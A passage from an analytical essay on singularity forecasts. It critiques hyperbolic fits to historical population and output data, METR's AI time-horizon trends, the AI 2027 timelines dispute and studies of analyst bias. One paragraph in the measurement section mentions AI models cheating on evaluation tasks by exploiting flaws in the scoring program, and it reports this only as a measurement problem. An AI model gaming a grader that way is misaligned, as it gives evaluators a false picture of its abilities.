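The singularity date depends heavily on the estimate of world population in AD 1. Assuming 500 million people in 1650, the two-point formula gives 2037 if there were 95 million people in AD 1, about 2500 if there were 170 million, and about 4120 if there were 300 million. The first date agrees very well with those from later periods. The data before 1650 therefore give a singularity in this century only if world population in Roman times was far smaller than historians now tend to think.

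In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane pointed out that most places had no census for most of that time, and that economists often use the published figures as if they were counts. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made a similar criticism of singularity models in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the estimates for early periods are too unreliable to show whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps.

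Interpolation makes this worse. Suppose a compiler has some evidence for the years 1 and 1000 and fills in the centuries between by assuming steady percentage growth. An analyst who uses the table gets eleven data points instead of two. The nine extra points add no information about history, but they make the margins of error look smaller, and a curve fitted to them partly recovers the compiler's assumption. If the compiler instead assumed that growth sped up over time, the analyst would find an acceleration that came from that assumption.

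Output figures have all the problems of population figures and are also not independent of them. Nobody recorded the world's output in AD 1, so compilers usually multiply the population by an assumed income per head, often close to subsistence. For most of history, estimated output is therefore nearly proportional to population. When both series appear hyperbolic, the output series only weakly confirms the pattern in population.

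### The acceleration that survives

The best reply to these criticisms is that the long-run acceleration is too large for bad data to explain. Estimates of world population range from about 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BCE and from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, which implies average growth of between 0.03% and 0.06% a year over those ten thousand years. Growth averaged 0.4% a year from 1650 to 1850 and 1.9% from 1950 to 1987. Even with the estimates least favourable to acceleration, the growth rate rose about thirtyfold between the first period and the last.

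This comparison rules out a single exponential for the whole period since farming began, but the periods it compares are very far apart. If 300 million people were alive in AD 1, growth from then until 1650 averaged only 0.03% a year, no faster than in the ten thousand years before. On a smooth hyperbola, growth should have sped up a lot over those 1,650 years.

Kremer tested the relationship behind the hyperbola more directly. Sandberg reports that growth rates were historically proportional to population, as Kremer's model predicts. Since then the relationship has reversed. The average population from 2010 to 2022 was about twice that of 1950 to 1987, so the model predicts growth of nearly 4% a year, but actual growth was 1.1%. The model assumes that everyone lives at subsistence level, and once technology makes people richer instead of more numerous, population is no longer a good measure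 of technology.

Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on a time series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from each other. By around 1500, the largest, Eurasia and Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is the order one would expect if larger populations produce more ideas, and errors in estimates of the Roman Empire's population could not have produced it. However, there are only a few such regions, and they differ in climate, crops and animals as well as size.

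Others have proposed different mechanisms for the same equation. In *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983), the physicist Richard Fowler built a theory on his earlier finding that growth depends on the square of the population. Bellina and colleagues get the square from reproduction, because the number of possible pairs of people rises with N². Taken literally, this would mean that each person has twice as many children when the world's population is twice as large, which is hard to believe. A good fit doesn't help us choose between pairs, ideas and von Foerster's cooperation as the mechanism, although they have very different implications for what happens next.

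### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

If the acceleration is real, its shape is still uncertain. Johansen and Sornette added oscillations to their more elaborate curve by letting the exponent be a complex number, which multiplies part of the hyperbola by a wave in the logarithm of the time remaining. Sandberg notes that they took the idea from physics, where similar oscillations appear before a material breaks. The wave's frequency, size and starting point are three more numbers to adjust, and with so few reliable population estimates, they almost guarantee a better fit. Adding the wave moved their date by 22 years.

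The physicist Sergey Kapitza kept growth proportional to the square of the population but allowed for the limited speed at which humans can reproduce. Sandberg reports that this removes the singularity and puts the turning point, when the yearly increase is largest, in 2000. That is fairly close, since the world added about 91 million people a year between 1987 and 1998 and about 83 million a year after that. Kapitza's version dates from 2006, long after the slowdown had begun, so it deserves less credit than a forecast from 1960 would. It still shows that two curves can be nearly the same for two thousand years and then diverge completely.

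In a 1998 paper that Sandberg summarises, the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over the last two million years with a sequence of exponential growth modes instead of a smooth curve. His preferred version has three modes, hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years respectively. Growth is roughly steady within each mode, and the change to the next takes less time than one doubling in the old mode. A hyperbola fitted the same data less well.

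Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola, and some of its better fit must come from this extra freedom. An early version added four exponentials, each with its own size and growth rate, so it had eight adjustable numbers, as does his preferred version. A hyperbola with a free exponent has three. The last mode, the industrial one, is also doubtful, since its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year, while the world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades. Either the industrial mode has not yet reached its full growth rate or the fit exaggerates that rate.

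Output never becomes infinite in Hanson's model of exponential modes, but the model can still imply another jump in the growth rate. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next jump should come this century. If it is as large as the last two, the economy would then double every 9 to 16 days. This forecast is based on only two past jumps, which is less data than most milestone lists have. Rejecting the hyperbola therefore doesn't settle whether growth will speed up dramatically again.

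Roodman's model handles one of the statistical problems better than the others do, because its random shocks carry over from one date to the next and it therefore doesn't treat successive estimates as independent. Fitting it still requires output figures going back to 10,000 BCE, which include many guesses. Its exponent of 1.55 also implies that every doubling of world output should raise the growth rate by about 46%. Output has doubled about twice since 1970, so growth should now be roughly twice as fast as it was then. Instead it has slowed, from around 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3%. In a model with random shocks, half a century of negative shocks can explain the slowdown. It could also mean that output no longer follows the curve, as happened earlier with population.

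## AI progress curves: how the time window and the equation shape the forecast

Researchers can test an AI model directly, so data on AI progress contain much less guesswork than estimates of the Roman population. But the data cover only a few years, so the choice of period and equation matters even more. In the best-known series, changing the starting year moves a typical forecast by about a year and a half, and the choice of equation determines whether the forecast includes a singularity.

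### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is how long a skilled human takes to do the task, not how long the model takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure for a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering:

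1. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
2. Each AI model attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its success rate p to the human time t: log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
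4. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t = α/β.

GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes. METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic axis against release dates. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR's original paper also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, and that the exponential fitted substantially better. So these data did not favour a singularity model from the start.

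The memory effect has little influence on this series, because METR can run GPT-4 on the same tasks as a newer model rather than rely on people's memory of how good it was. A small exception is that some old models are no longer available. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January 2026, it re-tested only 14 of 33 models and kept the old results for the three earliest.

Analysts can still cherry-pick data or choose an equation to suit their beliefs. For a projection to 2030, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits an exponential to only the 10 of 32 models in METR's data that have "gpt" in their names. This leaves out OpenAI's own o1 and o3 and every Anthropic model. Selecting models by name is less suspicious than picking points by eye, and the chart shows all 32 models, but readers can't tell how much the other 22 would have changed the slope.

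### Three windows, three forecasts

METR's January 2026 table gives doubling times for three periods, all ending with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. That model had a time horizon of 320 minutes. A work month of 167 hours (10,020 minutes) is about 31 times as long, so the horizon has to double 4.97 times to reach that length.

| Data used | Doubling time (days) | Days to a work month | Date |
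|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 976 | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 650 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 440 | February 2027 |

The equation is the same in every row, and so is the latest model. The whole difference comes from the starting year.

A longer window contains more models and leaves less room for choosing a convenient start date, but it may include technology that is no longer relevant. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained to work through problems step by step, in September 2024. If this permanently changed the rate of progress, the older data are misleading, but if it gave a one-off boost, the longer window is a better guide.

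The faster rate has held up in one later check. In March 2025, METR noticed a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, based on very few models. Ten months later, with several more models, the doubling time on the same tasks was nearly unchanged at 109 days. Dismissing the speed-up as noise in early 2025 would therefore have been too cautious.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. She recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that in January 2026 she predicted the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. Soon afterwards, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the slowest rate in the table, the horizon would be about 7 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and at the fastest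 it would be just under 10, so this single measurement is too imprecise to distinguish between the rates.

Very short windows give extreme results. In *AGI Progress Journal*, the blogger akimakimov used the latest six months of data and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a human a work month by July 2026. METR's tasks at the time could not have confirmed this, since the longest took a human about 30 hours.

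Changing the tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the new set better overall, but admits it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks.

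### An equation that contains its own date

Now suppose that the first doubling takes 130.8 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (117.7 days, then 105.9, and so on). Infinitely many doublings then take 130.8/0.1 = 1,308 days in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029.

The horizon after t days is

H = H₀ / (1 − t/1,308)^6.58,

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. This is a power law in the time remaining, with t* at day 1,308. In the equation x' = a·x^φ, it corresponds to a φ of about 1.15.

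Only the doubling time of 130.8 days comes from the data. The 10% reduction in each successive doubling time is an assumption. With a 5% reduction, the curve reaches infinity after 2,616 days, and with 15% it does so after 872. Any reduction above zero produces a singularity date, even if every AI model in the data lies exactly on an exponential.

| Horizon | Days if doubling time is fixed | Days if each doubling is 10% shorter |
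|---|---|---|
| One work month | 650 | 533 |
| One work year | 1,119 | 777 |
| Ten work years | 1,553 | 934 |
| 1,000 work years | 2,422 | 1,122 |
| Infinite | never | 1,308 |

Changing the equation moves the forecast for a work month by 117 days, much less than changing the window does. It moves the forecast for ten work years by 619 days. The further ahead the forecast is, the more it depends on the assumed equation and the less on the measurements.

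### The dispute over AI 2027

The best-known use of shrinking doubling times is in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its timelines model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder" that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply. They gave a probability of about 40% each to exponential growth and "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Their central estimates were a starting horizon of 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. With superexponential growth, these values make the horizon infinite after 45 months.

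The choice greatly affected Lifland's forecast because he thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the curve reaches infinity at the same time whatever the starting horizon is. A Reddit user had started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, about 36 doublings further back. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

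titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. The difference in fit was negligible, but one curve reached infinity by 2030 and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

A chart published with the scenario left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters said the models' time horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal replied that the chart included GPT-3.5, with a horizon of eight seconds, but not GPT-3, with a horizon of two, and that adding the missing points made the curve fit worse. This criticism of the chart is fair, but the simulations did not use its curve.

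One reason Lifland and Jurkovic expected doublings to get shorter was that going from one-month to two-month tasks may require less new skill than going from one day to two. If each doubling of task length adds 10% less difficulty than the one before, even an infinitely long task has finite difficulty. A steadily improving AI will eventually pass that level, and its horizon will then be infinite without any sudden jump in ability. The assumption is coherent, but it is a strong claim about tasks that nobody has measured. titotal doubts it because AI models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

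Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Elsewhere, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty. Difficulty can therefore level off for a stretch, but it does not flatten steadily over the range the tasks cover, which extends to 30 hours.

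The flat stretch also complicates Lifland and Jurkovic's other argument, that growth had sped up since 2024. On METR's tasks, the horizon rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Some of that rise may reflect a range of tasks that is easy to cross rather than faster progress in AI.

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged errors in the model, agreed to fix most of them, and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They disputed that the errors overturned their main conclusion about superhuman coders, and defended publishing an imperfect model because it lets others see and criticise the reasoning. Lifland's next version, also from June 2025, improved the model by treating the 10% as uncertain. But the curve still reaches infinity by some date for any positive value, so the uncertainty only widens the range of dates.

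The forecasters can reasonably reply, as Sandberg did about growth models in general, that a curve can be useful before it breaks down. They used theirs only until it reached the horizon for a superhuman coder, so they need to defend the speed-up they assumed before that point.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

A more familiar reason to expect acceleration is that AI helps build better AI. The AI 2027 model added this effect to all its curves, so even its "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially.

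According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides much better evidence than a curve fitted to release dates, because METR had access to internal data on computing power, training and unreleased models. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

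The result also depends on the window and the choice of models. METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Adding unreleased models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from 1.7 times to 1.9. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. Unreleased models are relevant evidence, but including them only in recent data would bias the comparison towards acceleration.

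Even a real doubling of the pace doesn't imply a singularity, because the pace would have to keep rising as capability rises. A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

### Curves that level off

Ge and colleagues used METR's data to argue that a plateau is as plausible as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's growth in minutes is fastest on 6 June 2025, then slows as the curve approaches a ceiling.

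The paper doesn't emphasise the logistic curve's ceiling, but it can be estimated roughly. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when growth is fastest, which here is 6 June. The leading models released just before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling is around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released only days after the last model in the data, scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, although its margin of error reached down to 110. Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours on the updated tasks, with the lower end of its range above five hours, so the logistic curve failed within three months of the last data point.

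The logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the two were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic to horizons in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizons. On the scale of minutes, a 10% error on a recent model with a horizon of 173 minutes adds about 300 to the total squared error, while predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, adds only 29. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

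Their more elaborate model multiplies two logistic curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning. As one technology levels off, the next takes over, so the product can look exponential for years. Each new wave needs a new breakthrough, which is a good reason not to treat a past exponential as a law. But a model with only two waves must end in a plateau, just as a model with ever-shorter doubling times must end in infinity. Their model hardly differs from METR's exponential until July 2026, so most of the data available when they wrote could not be used to test it.

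Later news suggests that growth has continued, at least on tasks a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer tasks in November 2026 and found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) modeled the number of well-known AI systems since 1950 as the sum of several logistic curves. They estimate that the current wave grew fastest in about 2024, and they expect a decline around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

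The data end in 2023, so the peak lies just beyond the last point, much like the peak in Modis's milestones. The equation is a sum of three logistic curves, so it cannot produce a singularity, whatever the data look like. With ten adjustable numbers, it will fit past waves well, but a good fit doesn't show whether a fourth wave is coming. A list of famous AI systems is a kind of milestone list, so the memory effect can occur here too. The number of systems is also a poor measure of how capable they are.

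The ceiling in the AI 2027 forecast had the same weakness as Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the US population. The forecasters fitted a logistic curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to predict when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human's score. They assumed a maximum score of 2.0 and reported that values between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. titotal pointed out that AI would never reach 1.5 if the maximum were 1.4, while an unconstrained fit put the scores near their maximum already.

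### How much weight the measurements can bear

The longest tasks matter most for the latest models, but they are the least well measured. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed humans on only five and estimated the times for the rest. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of more than two doublings.

Some errors move all the horizons without changing the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which shifts a forecast by about 157 days at one doubling every 130.8 days. Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they could make the doubling time wrong. This could happen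 if, for example, METR recruited stronger engineers for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

METR's March 2026 correction was of this more troublesome kind. It lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which made the curve slightly less steep. If the doubling time stays the same, a 20% cut to the latest horizon delays the forecast date for a work-month horizon by about 42 days. The delay is longer if the slope also falls.

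Models can also cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR revised or removed some tasks because they made cheating too easy. If a model cheats on three of the 31 longest tasks, counting those attempts as successes instead of failures raises its success rate on those 31 tasks by about ten percentage points. Analysts who use different rules for cheating can therefore get different horizons from the same runs.

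The shape of the curve also depends on the unit of measurement. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement in AI, so the claim that capability is growing exponentially has no clear meaning. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on the scale that psychologists use for exams, and after rescaling, the results almost matched the logarithm of METR's horizons. The same progress is therefore exponential in minutes and roughly linear in exam-style ability. Lewis's objection applies to any claim that AI capability in general is heading for infinity, but not to a forecast of when AI will complete month-long software tasks.

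METR's tasks also favour work with a clear right answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 tests, which included tasks that require judgment. AI models had to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful.

Progress on real work has been substantial but uneven. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures are far below what METR's chart and AI 2027 would lead people to expect, and that the gap is growing.

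The growth rate in OpenAI's figures depends on the success rate chosen. Putting the figures into METR's equation, with three and six hours as rough midpoints, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes, and at that rate it would take well over a year to double. These are crude estimates from four numbers, and the 80% figures lie outside the range OpenAI reported. But they suggest how Naam can see slow growth at 80% while other analysts see rapid growth at 50%.

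## Do analysts' beliefs decide which model they fit?

Sandberg's last warning implies that, given the same data, someone who already expects a singularity is more likely than a doubter to fit an equation that contains one. Some well-known disagreements look like this. Modis and Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same milestones, and the AI 2027 forecasters and their critic titotal disagreed about which curves the same AI measurements could support. But any of them could have formed their beliefs after looking at the data.

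A good test would record analysts' beliefs, then give them all the same series, let them choose the equation, and compare the choices of believers and doubters. A better test would also disguise the series. If analysts fit hyperbolas to "world output" more often than to the same numbers labelled as the growth of a bacterial colony, the label must be responsible. Nobody seems to have run such a test with singularity models, so the closest evidence comes from social scientists who studied each other.

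It also matters whether an analyst who "believes in" a singularity expects one or wants one. Wanting to see a singularity is no reason to fit a hyperbola. An analyst who expects hyperbolic growth for good independent reasons can justifiably fit one, but would be wrong to count the resulting singularity date as further evidence, because a hyperbola fitted to any steadily rising series produces such a date.

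### Many teams, one dataset

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the teams had the same records of 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. They chose their own statistical methods and which other factors to adjust for, such as a player's position or league. After a first round, the teams saw comments on their methods and could revise their analyses.

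The final odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning the odds of a red card were 11% lower for players with very dark skin, to 2.93, meaning they were almost three times as high. The median was 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams adjusted for 21 different sets of variables.

Silberzahn and colleagues also surveyed the analysts' beliefs about the answer at several stages. Neither their prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the differences in results. This counts against a strong effect of belief, but 29 teams are too few to rule out a moderate one. If the true correlation between belief and result were 0.3, it would be statistically significant in only about a third of studies this size.

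In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 161 researchers in 73 teams, on a more political question: whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They classified every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the results remained unexplained. The researchers' expertise and expectations couldn't explain the differences either, according to *The replication crisis* (2022), a University of Luxembourg press text.

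### Did views on immigration predict the results?

Breznau later reached a different conclusion from the same experiment. Before the analysis began, the organisers had asked participants whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to classify 31 of 71 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration, and the rest as moderate. The teams had produced 1,253 statistical models.

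On average, the pro-immigration teams found that immigration slightly increases support for social programmes, and the anti-immigration teams found that it slightly reduces support. The raw difference was 0.033 on the study's scale, but it grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, statistical skill, experience and size. The adjusted difference is about two thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the results, so the effect is large if it is real.

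Five decisions accounted for 68% of the adjusted difference. They included whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as the number of arrivals each year, and whether to use all available countries. No single decision mattered much, but some combinations gave unusually high or low results. Only pro-immigration teams used the combinations with the highest results, and only anti-immigration teams used those with the lowest.

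Borjas and Breznau say the 2022 analysis missed this because it adjusted for the teams' modelling choices. Suppose that, when fitting singularity models, believers nearly always choose hyperbolas and doubters nearly always choose exponentials. Their beliefs then affect their results through the choice of equation. If we compare only analysts who used the same equation, we miss this effect, because believers and doubters who fit the same equation get the same results. I think this part of the argument is right whatever one makes of the immigration data.

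The evidence for the effect is less solid. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams'. But if the nine anti-immigration teams were typical, they produced only about 160 models in total, so 11.9% is about 19 models, roughly what one team usually submitted. Even in the preferred analysis, the teams' views and all their other recorded characteristics together explained only 7% of the variation. In City Journal, Borjas and Breznau themselves describe the average effect as small and put more weight on the extremes.

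Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had compared teams with similar mixes of disciplines. Four teams had no others in their categories to be compared with, so their 80 estimates, which went against the ideology hypothesis, effectively dropped out. With these estimates included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when Auspurg and Brüderl used the outcome measure and weighting of the 2022 paper.

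Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that the criticism doesn't require them to change their conclusions. They ran 883 models and found an effect at the 10% significance level in 88% of them. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that supports the critics, reports that Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found no significant effect in 81. The two sides disagree about which models are reasonable, so running more models can't settle the matter.

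The post also points out that an association needs a theoretical explanation if it is close to zero before adjustment and significant afterwards. Borjas and Breznau adjust for discipline because training can influence both a researcher's politics and methods, but it is less clear why that influence should hide an effect instead of exaggerating it. A reader of the post raised the more basic problem that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for welfare programmes, so a "positive" result isn't what every supporter of immigration would want to find.

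The experiment therefore gives at most weak evidence that researchers' views affected their results, and much stronger evidence that researchers can disagree widely for reasons that have little to do with their views. Korotayev gets 2029 from a list and Bellina and colleagues get 2058, but that gap is no sign that either had a preferred answer.

### Why singularity fits may leave more room for belief

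The studies of red cards and immigration may underestimate the problem for singularity models. In the red card study, adjusting for a player's position doesn't guarantee a finding that referees are biased. But choosing a hyperbola guarantees a singularity date, and choosing an exponential or logistic rules one out. An analyst can therefore reach a preferred conclusion with one decision, without needing several to combine in the right way.

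The teams in these experiments also had to use the data they received. People who fit singularity models usually choose their own data, and they may decide which events count as milestones after seeing what would fit a curve. They also choose whether to publish. The organisers collected every team's final result, but someone who tries a hyperbola and finds a poor fit may never report it.

On the other hand, singularity fits involve fewer possible adjustments, and outsiders can often check them with a spreadsheet. A reader who distrusts a hyperbola can fit an exponential to the same 27 dates in a few minutes. Analysts' beliefs can still influence which model they choose first, but these checks make that influence easier to expose.

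Other researchers' judgments don't necessarily correct for the influence of an analyst's beliefs. In the immigration experiment, participants scored the other teams' methods without seeing their results. Moderate teams got the best average score, 0.35 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.03 for anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that reviewers may simply have preferred familiar methods. Economists could likewise give a hyperbola low marks because few of them use one.

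### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

A more personal bias would be to choose a date one hopes to live to see. Kelly named this idea the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. According to the law, people predict that AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested it with a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human ability.

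Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% probability if the forecaster gave one. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. The predicted date for AI was within five years of the forecaster's expected death in only 12 of those 55 (22%).

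They don't say how many to expect by chance. If the 55 dates were spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after, about nine would fall in that ten-year window, so 12 is hardly remarkable. But the test is narrow, because a date 20 years before death counts against the law, even though someone who wants to see AI would presumably be even happier with that date.

They found more support for the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away than for the idea that forecasters, wishing to live to see AI, predict it for the end of their own lives. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. Forecasters who always expect AI in about 20 years would give the same delay at any age, while those who predict it for the end of their lives would give a delay that shrinks by a year with every birthday. Still, a 20-year delay falls within the expected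 lifetime of almost anyone under 60, so a weaker wish to live to see AI could also be influencing the predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the 62 expert predictions and the 33 non-expert predictions looked almost identical, but this result came from misreading a column in the spreadsheet. Katja Grace identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a 2016 post for the research project AI Impacts, and reported that Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Some people who had made several predictions, including Kurzweil and Schmidhuber, were in both groups.

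This error doesn't affect the lifetime test or the cluster around 20 years, because neither depends on who was an expert. However, some forecasters appear more than once, which makes the sample less informative than 95 separate opinions. The paper's comparison with 15 failed predictions is also weak, because those 15 are among the 95, and this overlap partly explains why the two groups have similar delays.

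Slow feedback is another reason to expect bias. Armstrong and Sotala list conditions under which experts usually judge well, and one of the most important is learning quickly whether they were right. Weather forecasters find out every day, but people who predict AI or a singularity decades ahead may never find out, so an error caused by wishful thinking can last an entire career.

### Schmidhuber's birth year

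In 2006, Schmidhuber was unusually frank about how his wishes might bias his work. After listing events that converge on 2040, he told readers that he was born in 1963, was very interested in witnessing that moment, and should perhaps not expect to live long past it. He warned that this might lead him to find patterns that suited his wishes and ignore others. He had spaced the list using an 80-year lifetime. If he lived that long, he would die in 2043, so his date fits the Maes-Garreau law very well.

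The disclosure shows a motive, but not that it had any effect. To see how much it could have affected the result, we can move the date of convergence to 2100, when Schmidhuber would be 137, and count back in the same doubling steps.

| Lifetimes before convergence | Schmidhuber's list (2040) | The same steps from 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1880: electricity, combustion engines | 1940: computers, nuclear energy |
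| 4 | 1720: Enlightenment, first steam engines | 1780: Industrial Revolution |
| 8 | 1400: Renaissance, guns, Western printing | 1460: Western printing |
| 16 | 760: printing in China, spread of Islamic science | 820: algebra in Baghdad |
| 32 | 520 BCE: Greek democracy and science | 460 BCE: Greek democracy and science |

The second list seems about as good as the first, and the older entries barely move. So the events did not determine Schmidhuber's choice of 2040. He had another reason for the date, since his separate list of computing breakthroughs converged between 2030 and 2040, but he had also chosen those breakthroughs himself.

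Other people who predicted singularity dates don't fit the pattern as well. Von Foerster was born in 1911, so his 2026 date fell on what would have been his 115th birthday. Henry Adams would have been 83 in 1921, his first date, and 187 in 2025, his second. These cases are too few to test anything, but they show that some people publish dates they can't expect to live to see.

Forgetting could also have produced a date a few decades ahead, as it did in the retention model. Forgetting would make t* depend on when the author compiled the list, whereas wishful thinking would make it depend on when the author was born. Comparing lists that a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old compiled independently in the same year would help to separate the two explanations, but existing lists are too few and too different for this.

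### Equations chosen to exclude an explosion

People who find explosive growth absurd can also choose equations that rule it out. Sandberg gives the example of Hakenes and Irmen, who amended a 2004 model of knowledge so that growth could not be faster than exponential. In a later paper they said that in any plausible account, knowledge must not become infinite at a finite date, and must approach zero in the infinite past without reaching zero at any finite date.

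These conditions settle the shape of the curve without any data. Take the general equation x' = a·x^φ, where x is now the amount of knowledge:

- If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, which breaks the first condition.
- If φ is below 1, x^(1−φ) rises along a straight line. Followed backwards, that line reaches zero at a finite date, which breaks the second.
- Only φ = 1 is left, and growth must be exactly exponential.

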